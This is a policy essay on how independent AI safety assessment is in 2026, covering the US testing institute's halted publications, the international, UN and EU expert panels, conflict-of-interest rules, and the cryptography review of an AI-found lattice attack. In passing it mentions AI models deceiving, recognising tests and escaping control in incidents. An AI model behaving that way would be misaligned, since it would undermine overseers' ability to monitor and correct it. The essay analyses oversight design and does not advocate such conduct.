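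Jake Taylor, whom Tech Policy Press credits with establishing the institute under its second name, also wanted more openness, arguing in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that safety benchmarks for powerful systems have to be public and interpretable. Taylor now runs an AI company, so has a stake in how the government does its testing.

On the evidence available, the halt reflects political control rather than industry capture. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence that the industry pushed for the change, and so far there is none. American developers do benefit when their weaknesses stay private, but OpenAI had called for a stronger institute the week before the halt became public. Even staff who owe nothing to the companies work for officials who can stop them from publishing. Those officials needed no new law to do it because no statute sets out the institute's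 duties.

### Closer to the White House

On 12 October The Information reported that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing that story, they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute about six months earlier, so Cairncross had apparently already received that invitation when he helped to order the halt. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

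In November, the Associated Press gave a slightly different account, in which two former officials said the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, so it is hard to tell whether this was an earlier stage of the same arrangement or a looser one that replaced it.

Critics told the news agency that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money.

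The case for giving the institute more influence is stronger than it may sound, because it had very little. Over the summer its parent, the Commerce Department, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The institute seems to have tested the technology only days before it went offline, and its results seem to have had little effect. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a contest among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles had been receptive to Bessent's worry about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Careful testing does little good if nobody with power reads the results, and officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross are more likely to be present when decisions are made.

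An institute can have influence in government and still publish its findings. The British institute has direct links to the prime minister's office and publishes results that embarrass companies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety documents for their 2026 models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The American institute may have shared its findings privately, but the public still doesn't learn of them. In September, Cairncross's office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to temporarily withhold new models from the British testers, which suggests that he wants tight control of test results, whoever produces them.

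Kratsios also co-chairs the science council, so having the institute report to him could give the council the institute's test results. But the institute is also the government's best unclassified check on the council's conclusions. If its results contradicted the council's report, the council's co-chair would be one of the officials with a say over publishing them.

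## Do international expert panels reach different judgments?

White House officials could stop CAISSI from publishing because one government employs all its testers. An international panel is harder to silence, since no single country appoints all its members. In 2026 the *International AI Safety Report*, a United Nations panel and a European Union panel all covered frontier AI. The three treat people from AI companies very differently. Even so, their judgments differ less than their wording does, partly because they share members and sources.

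### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain asked for a scientific assessment of advanced AI, which Yoshua Bengio has chaired since. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), names 33 writers besides Bengio. Eighteen work at universities or academic research institutes, and 12 at think tanks and small research organisations, several of which study catastrophic risk from AI. Two are independent, and one works for a British government research agency. None lists an AI developer as an employer.

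People outside the writing team can only comment on the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback but does not approve the text. The countries named include China but not the United States. Eighteen companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, also reviewed a draft, as did 30 organisations listed as civil society. The writers accept comments "where appropriate", so no government or company has a veto. The British government is the most closely involved. It owns the copyright, and its AI Security Institute supplies nine of the secretariat's 14 staff.

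The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first also covered, to focus on the dangers of frontier AI, where there is the least evidence.

| Risk | What the writers concluded | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Criminals and state-linked hackers already use AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
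| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions; several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices | How far the difficulty of getting materials still holds attackers back |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the abilities it would require, but they are improving | How likely it is, on which expert opinion "varies greatly" |

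On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues cite some experts who find human extinction plausible and others who think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. They trace the dispute to differing expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will deploy it. Identifying these differences is more useful than averaging opinions, because researchers can collect evidence on each point.

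But the writers put no probability on either view, and nobody signs a dissent. Under the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including Bengio. Two Princeton computer scientists known for doubting catastrophic forecasts took part, Arvind Narayanan as an adviser and Sayash Kapoor as a writer. Readers cannot tell how many other contributors agree with them.

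### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the secretary-general runs an open call and recommends 40 people, whom the Assembly appoints for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflict of interest, but a conflict does not disqualify them.

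There were more than 2,600 candidates for the panel. The Assembly approved the final list by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the United States called the panel an "overreach" of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained and raised a possible conflict of interest involving Russia's nominee. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops AI models.

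The table sorts members by the company ties listed in their official biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. It leaves out Rappler, the news site that co-chair Maria Ressa co-founded.

| Company tie | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Works for a large American technology company | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) | 4 |
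| Senior post at another company | Neznamov (Sberbank), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut) | 4 |
| Founded a technology company but now has another main job | Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions) | 3 |
| None mentioned | | 29 |

At least 11 of the 40 members, or 28 per cent, have a company tie, compared with 12 of the 13 people on the American president's science council. The true figure for the 40 members is probably higher, because their biographies are only two or three lines long and don't cover shares, grants or consulting.

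The members' geographical balance partly reflects their nationality rather than where they work. The members counted for Senegal and Latvia teach at Princeton, the one for Iran at Carnegie Mellon, and the one for Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Their outlooks may be more alike than the list of countries suggests.

Governments do not approve what the UN's AI panel writes. Oweke, who has represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have more say in what the panel writes, but richer countries refused. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a compromise in which a separate council could review the report and add footnotes. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, and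 a full assessment cycle takes six or seven years.

The AI panel worked much faster, first meeting in March 2026 and publishing the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July. Its members warned that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill", because developers know far more about their systems than anyone else and mostly choose which test data to share. They were about as cautious as Bengio and colleagues on biological weapons, concluding that AI was lowering the expertise an attacker needs but that the size of the danger was "poorly understood". The panel did not assess autonomous weapons because military uses of AI are outside its mandate.

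### The case against the UN report

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the main criticism, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the panel criticises developers for testing their own products but relies on the results. They also argued that the panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophe mirrors the research of some of its most prominent members. Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea.

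The complaint about evidence is strong. No Anthropic employee sits on the panel, but the panel's long passage on hacking is about Anthropic's Mythos model and relies on the company's account of how the model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. But the evidence is unusually good for a company account, because OpenBSD's maintainers can check whether the flaw exists, though outsiders can't as easily check how many times the model failed.

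The complaint about priorities is weaker. Of the eight main findings, only the ones on testing and on AI agents deal at length with systems that might escape control. Most of the rest concern inequality between countries, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights. These topics reflect the interests of the panel as a whole. Ressa campaigns against disinformation, and Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights online. The panel cites a paper co-written by another member, Anna Korhonen, for its claim that AI neglects most of the world's languages. The panel's passage on open models mentions Llama, Gemma and GigaChat without saying that members' employers make them. Any history of open models would include Llama, but the panel should have told readers about these connections.

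Tucker and colleagues also asked for published declarations of each member's interests and the amounts donors gave. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave. It also settles for "broad consensus" and says no member has to endorse every point, although its job includes recording disagreements.

The panel's report says that members had full discretion over its content, have promised not to take instructions from any government, and plan to consult outside experts before the next reports. These safeguards address concerns about political control better than concerns about evidence. On a United Nations page about the report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, whose office coordinates the panel's secretariat, called the realities it describes "independently verified". But the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing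 research, which is different from verifying it.

### Europe keeps the experts and the interested parties apart

The European Union's AI Act creates two advisory bodies, and the Commission, the EU's executive, appointed the members of both on 1 June 2026. The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics. The advisory forum has 174 members chosen from more than 700 applicants, including companies, start-ups, civil society groups and academics. The forum's membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and large firms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). This division resembles the American one between special government employees and representatives, except that the EU puts the two kinds of adviser on separate bodies.

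The European Commission's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) bars panel members from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their two-year term. This rule would exclude the UN panel members who work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. An earlier draft required members to have no conflicts of interest, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). On a plain reading, the final rule does not cover a job that ended a month before the term began, or a contract between a company and the member's university. Members must declare their interests, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

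Besides advising, the panel can vote by simple majority, 31 of 60 members, to send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union, or that it belongs in the Act's "systemic risk" category. The law presumes that a model belongs in that category if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The alert lets the Commission demand documents from the developer, test the model and ask for changes. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the AI Office to request information from a developer, though the office may refuse (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026)).

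The European Commission picks which panel members work on most tasks, but members can start preparing an alert whenever they like, according to its *Article 7 Performance of tasks and preparation of documents*. The Pentagon's new science board does not have this freedom.

The panel has produced little so far. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which models had escaped control, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself (European Commission). It does not appear to have published a conclusion or issued an alert since.

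The United Nations also has a body for industry, though it is less clearly separate from the scientific panel. The week the panel's report came out, Axios revealed a new AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda, with Amazon's Andy Jassy among its members (Common Dreams). Salesforce's chief scientist, Savarese, sits on the scientific panel.

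### Three treatments of loss of control

| Panel | Date | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | February 2026, with evidence up to December 2025 | Current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" |
| United Nations panel | July 2026 | The risk "grows significantly" as AI agents gain autonomy, and current oversight cannot adequately manage it |
| European Union panel | October 2026 | Discussed "incidents of loss of control" that had already happened; no published verdict |

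Much of the apparent rise in alarm across these judgments comes from differences in definition. Bengio and colleagues count only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The British institute's July test, in which agents attacked real targets, would not qualify because staff soon contained them. The European panel's "incidents" must be events of this smaller kind. A person could consistently believe both that such incidents are happening and that no current model could escape permanently.

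A report's date also affects its judgments. Bengio and colleagues wrote that long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible", but by the autumn models could work through long tasks on their own. Newer evidence does not account for the UN panel's stronger wording, however. The panel's main paragraph on loss of control cites no sources. Elsewhere, the panel cites papers from 2024 and 2025 for its statements on deception and on models that recognise tests, and a 2015 paper for its statement that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped.

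Membership explains little of the difference between the two reports. Bengio led both, and two of the February report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel. Four large technology companies had staff on the UN panel, and none had staff among the February report's writers. If company employees had softened the UN text, it should have expressed less concern than the February report, but it expresses more.

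How each group drafted its text probably matters more. Bengio and colleagues wrote eight pages on loss of control, and many reviewers, some of them sceptical, read the drafts. The UN members had three months to agree on a short report about nearly everything AI affects, so qualifications were easy to lose. Their main paragraph on loss of control does not mention that some experts find it implausible.

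Unlike JASON in 2017, neither report dismisses the danger, but their agreement should not count as two independent opinions. The UN panel cites Bengio's report at least seven times. European panel member Charlotte Stix of the University of Cambridge helped write Bengio's report, and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also of Cambridge, reviewed it informally, so another panel drawn from the same circle would add little.

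### Independent members and independent evidence

Panel members with no stake in AI companies can still depend on those companies for information. Suppose the ten unbiased outsiders in the earlier example all rely on company tests that understate the risk by 0.1. Their typical error rises from 0.106 to 0.146, nearly as high as the biased insiders' 0.156. Doubling the panel to twenty outsiders lowers the error only to 0.140, because they all rely on the same tests.

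The February report's conclusion on biological weapons is an example. Its writers do not work for AI companies, but the most striking fact they cite is that several developers, after testing their own models, could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop such weapons. The independent scientists were repeating the companies' judgment, which is still useful because a company's warning about its own product is more informative than its reassurance. If the companies had reported that their tests found no danger, the writers would have had few ways to check.

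Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside references that come from AI companies so that readers can discount them. In the chapter on loss of control, about one reference in six has one. This share makes the evidence look more independent than it is, because much of the other research also needs a company's help. For example, one figure reproduces extracts from the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model about whether it was being tested. OpenAI does not show ordinary users that reasoning in full, and the outside researchers who published the extracts had worked with the company.

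The UN panel cannot require developers to share unpublished information. Voluntary access agreements, like those the British institute has signed, would give it more evidence, but it would then risk losing that access. Of the three, only the European panel has a legal route to a developer's private records, through the AI Office. Its members must keep what they learn that way confidential, so the public may see any alert they issue without the evidence behind it.

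## Which rules bring in expertise without capture?

The European Union keeps AI company employees off its scientific panel and hears from them in a separate forum. Governments have tried many other ways to use insiders' knowledge without letting them decide the conclusions. The most common, disclosure and recusal, have the weakest evidence. Rules about who pays the assessors, who writes the report and who can suppress it seem better supported.

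### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure loses little expertise, because the conflicted member stays in the room. But it doesn't block any route of influence, so readers have to discount what the member says. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested how well people do this. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average, and advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20. When the guessers knew about the payment for high guesses, the advisers' figure rose to about $24. These guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and did worse than guessers who didn't know about the payment.

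A department with good technical staff should be better at discounting advice for an adviser's interests than volunteers in a laboratory experiment. Outside readers can't do this when the adviser's disclosure is confidential, as Eric Schmidt's was. The European Commission publishes its advisers' declarations, so outside readers can at least try.

When a member recuses, the panel loses that member's knowledge of the matter as well as their vote. The loss is small if the question is narrow and other members can cover it, but a broad question can require most of the panel to withdraw. If everyone on the president's science council with a large known stake in frontier AI withdrew from its risk study, three of the 13 members would remain: a farm technology entrepreneur, a cryptocurrency founder and a quantum physicist.

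Officials therefore grant waivers to experts with conflicts of interest. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to cut its rate of waivers for drug committees by a quarter over five years. The agency then struggled to fill seats, and Congress dropped the cap in 2012. Members with conflicts had almost never decided a vote, so the cap had brought little benefit to offset the vacancies.

### Selling shares and waiting

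Selling shares ends a member's financial stake but does not change their friendships, outlook or job prospects. Selling suits full-time officials such as Ian Hogarth, who sold his stake in Anthropic, much better than people who advise for a few days a year. American tax law lets officials who have to sell postpone the tax on their gains, but this does not apply to special government employees, the category that covers most outside experts. Staff at private AI companies may also have to wait until the company arranges a sale.

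Waiting periods are meant to keep the prospect of future jobs from influencing officials. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, though they can immediately take a job at a company they oversaw. The evidence on whether future jobs bend judgment is mixed. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had mostly been tougher in their cases than those who stayed, probably because winning a hard case shows employers a lawyer's skill. AI testers may be closer to the lawyers, since breaking a company's safeguards in six hours is a good way to impress that company. The British institute's record is consistent with this.

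A long ban on returning to industry would hurt recruitment, because many of the British institute's staff took a large pay cut for what they regard as a temporary job. A long wait before joining government would be worse, because someone who left an AI company two years ago has missed most of the development of agents that work alone for a day. American ethics rules are less restrictive. New officials normally stay out of specific matters involving a former employer for one year, so a tester would lose access to one company's models for that year but could work on all the others.

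### Testifying without voting

The World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, separates advising from deciding more strictly. Scientists without conflicting interests write its assessments and vote on the classification. The agency can invite experts who have essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest as specialists, who may join the discussion but may not draft text about the cancer data or help decide the classification. Companies can send observers, who may speak only when the chair allows it. At the 2015 glyphosate meeting, these rules prevented both Monsanto's observer and the specialist, Christopher Portier, a statistician who worked part-time for an environmental group, from voting.

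A panel that lets insiders testify but not vote or draft limits their influence while keeping most of their expertise. Insiders who can't draft may miss a misreading in the text, but the panel can invite written corrections, as the *International AI Safety Report* does with companies. Nobody seems to have measured whether the rule changes verdicts. It also doesn't control which evidence the panel sees. In the glyphosate dispute, the choice of studies probably mattered more than who voted, and an AI company's engineer who only testifies still decides which tests to mention.

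### Opponents and dissents

Putting well-informed opponents on the same panel helps counter shared bias. In theory, two advisers with opposite biases can reveal more together than either would alone. The 1978 review of the reactor study, which included both critics and defenders, is an encouraging example. But few critics of the AI companies know enough to take part, and opponents who must agree on every sentence can strike out each other's best points.

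Published dissents let panel members report findings that the rest of the panel might leave out. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100 flights, while managers put it at one in 100,000. He threatened to take his name off the report unless it included his own account, and the commission printed it as an appendix. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

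Giving panel members a right to dissent doesn't reduce the panel's expertise, but it somewhat weakens the authority of its report, because officials who dislike the report can quote the dissenter. A dissent would have helped readers of the National Security Commission on AI's unanimous report.

### A duty to publish, and protection from dismissal

If an assessor must publish, neither a company nor a minister can bury a result. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register in advance what they would measure, only 2 did. Trials also changed in other ways over those years, but treatments are unlikely to have become so much worse.

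A government institute could register each test of an AI model when the test began and publish the result by a fixed date. Companies that aren't required to hand over their models might then refuse to, because they couldn't predict the publicity. Publishing some results would also help criminals. The institute could mostly address that problem by registering the test and its date but withholding the details. Such a register would have made the 2026 halt at CAISI much more noticeable.

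Protection from dismissal guards only against political control, and it may leave a government with a member whose knowledge is out of date, which in AI could take a year. Fixed terms also protect members less than they used to. The National Science Board's staggered six-year terms did not keep its members from being dismissed, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) cites recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, that limit how independent federal agencies can be. The president cannot dismiss the members of an advisory body that belongs to Congress, and the United States once had one built for this purpose.

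### The Office of Technology Assessment

Around 1970 Congress had to vote on supersonic airliners and missile defences with little technical advice except from the executive branch and lobbyists. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, hired the director for a six-year term and approved its studies, most of which committee chairs had requested.

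For each study the staff assembled an advisory panel, usually of ten to twenty people. A panel on a chemical might include its manufacturers, a trade union, an environmental group and university scientists. Members supplied data and criticised the plan and the drafts, which the staff also sent to dozens of other reviewers. But the staff wrote the report. It listed the panel's names beside a notice that members did not necessarily approve of the contents and that the office took full responsibility for them.

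Interested parties could correct mistakes but could not delete findings. The reports did not require unanimous agreement, so the most sceptical member could not dictate the wording. The board voted on whether to release a report but did not rewrite it. The reports set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending any, which kept the office's findings separate from the politics of acting on them.

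The design took a few years to work. At first, board members could place their own aides on the office's staff, and many Republicans thought the office served Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who wrote a history of the office, argued that it became neutral because it had to please both parties, an incentive that a body answering to one president lacks.

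The Office of Technology Assessment was willing to reach conclusions that the Pentagon and its contractors had strong reasons to dislike. In 1988 it judged that President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles had a significant probability of failing catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, because nobody could test its software under realistic conditions. JASON and the Defense Science Board later raised a similar concern about AI.

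By the 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1 per cent of what Congress spent on itself. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. Critics also complained that studies often took 18 months or more, too long to inform many votes, and that other agencies and the National Academies did similar work. Some conservatives still resented the missile reports. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, tried and failed to save the office, and it closed in September 1995.

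Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment but never repealed the law that created it. A 2019 House proposal to restart it with $6 million was not enacted. A board balanced between the parties had protected the office's reports but not its budget, and few voters noticed when it closed.

### The Government Accountability Office

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), took over some of this work in 2002. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him or her. Gene Dodaro served a full term, under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden. GAO publishes nearly all its unclassified reports, though the member of Congress who requested a report can delay its release for up to 30 days.

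For GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026), staff read the literature and agency documents, interviewed people in agencies, universities and companies, and held a multi-day meeting with experts from all three. As at the old office, outsiders supplied knowledge and government staff controlled the text. The staff found that AI has let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, and that AI agents have begun to carry out several stages of an attack with little human help. In one case from February 2026, a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into devices with weak passwords.

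The staff then set out 16 policy options without recommending any. Some would suit companies, such as harmonising cybersecurity requirements. Others would reduce their sales, especially one that would keep autonomous and unpredictable AI out of important functions until it is certified. A panel of AI executives would be unlikely to propose that option.

The method has two limits. First, GAO took both of the attacks it highlights from industry reporting. Unlike an AI safety institute, it does not test frontier models itself, and it has no general right to see a private company's unreleased ones. Second, its four questions covered what attackers and defenders can do, what hinders defenders and what policymakers might try, but not how likely a disaster is.

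### A review in two weeks

In November 2026 a group of cryptographers assessed, in 14 days, a new quantum attack that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude had found. The attack is on the kind of problem that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. NIST chose these two systems as American standards because a large quantum computer could break the older systems that protect most internet traffic. Both use lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in geometric problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

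Anthropic showed its results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on 16 November, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group published its view on 30 November, the same day Anthropic published its papers.

Two researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, started the cryptographers' review group to link AI companies, NIST and academics, and about 20 lattice specialists met at MIT, according to Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an automated news report of remarks by a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation. No government appointed the group. An Anthropic employee first announced it publicly and said that it was not Anthropic's. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) notes that the group's website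 did not explain how it would choose incidents or whether it had any formal authority.

CIRG's website lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Seventeen list only universities or research institutes as affiliations. The other four list companies, none of them an AI developer: IBM, the cryptography firms QEDIT and Duality Technologies, and Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm of a member of the president's science council.

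Their real stake was intellectual. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped to design both standards, and he and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan were among the inventors of a mathematical problem that the attack targets. Duality sells software built on lattices. Any bias these members had would have been towards reassurance.

They did reassure, but they showed their reasoning. The standards build their locks from blocks of a fixed size, 256, and add more blocks for more security. The attack's advantage over older methods grows with block size, so bigger blocks would add much less protection from quantum computers than cryptographers had thought. At the size in use, the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations against the weakest version of either standard. The best earlier attacks need something like 2¹⁴⁰, which is already out of reach.

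NIST gave its own view three days later.

| | Review group, 30 November | NIST, 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Are the standards safe? | The attack "falls far short" of breaking them | "remains confident" in them |
| Reasons | An estimate of the attack's cost, with assumptions | No technical details |
| Outlook for the attack | Improvement likely; unclear whether it will matter | None given |
| Advice | Keep moving to the new standards at their highest security levels, combine different systems, and standardise more alternatives | Move faster, starting with the most critical systems |

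NIST (2026) and the group agree on the main point, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because NIST owns the standards and the group includes someone who helped design them. The group's advice that NIST standardise systems built on other mathematics, even less efficient ones, is more persuasive because it went against what the designers had worked for. The group also called for more spending on cryptography research, which panels of professors often do.

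Moving quickly created problems with secrecy. Drake blamed the rumours before publication on leaks from a review circle that was too large and worked over Slack. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praised the group but noted that its sudden appearance made people think encryption had collapsed.

The company also chose what the group saw. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that both companies had found separate weaknesses in cryptography already in use, had told the US government, and were consulting it on what to publish and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but no outside panel has published an assessment of that claim. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) writes that he understands the experts who know the details to be sworn to secrecy, and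 that he thinks NIST's expression of confidence covers only the published lattice work. There are good reasons not to publish instructions for breaking encryption, but as a result the public got independent review of only the less worrying discovery.

CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Such reports would partly correct for selective evidence and take the companies little effort. Drake said the organisers hope to turn the group into an independent non-profit, which would then need a funder.

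### Accrediting the evaluators

Under the White House Accord, companies are to hire their own outside auditors by the end of December. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists objects to letting companies pick the firms that judge them. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect a fee from companies that opt in, and assign each one an auditor. Auditors would then have no reason to please the companies they examine, since those companies could neither hire nor drop them.

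The evidence for this idea is unusually good. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit on soot and dust, when 59 per cent actually did. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment that assigned some plants an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, and spot-checked their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment did by itself.

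But it is much harder to measure whether a model is dangerous than to measure soot. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for judging how well generative AI can attack or defend computers, so a clearinghouse might accredit firms to apply tests that mean little. If the fee is optional, the companies with the most to hide can stay out, and those that join can threaten to leave. The clearinghouse would also be under the same government whose officials told CAISI to stop publishing. The memo recommends that Congress set it up, partly because of growing partisan influence on agencies, but a statute could not stop an administration from choosing a friendly director. Randomly assigning auditors also doesn't help much if nearly all the qualified ones used to work at the same few companies and safety groups.

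The Federation of American Scientists' later memo on classified model testing names four federally funded research centres that could serve as outside assessors, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, and they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. The federation acknowledges that another layer of checking would take time and resources, which matters when the government has at most 30 days with a model. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models, because outsiders currently can't tell why one firm qualifies and another doesn't.

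The research centres would be well protected from the companies but poorly protected from the Pentagon, which funds them. When the Pentagon wanted to get rid of JASON in 2019, it sent the order to MITRE, which managed JASON's contract.
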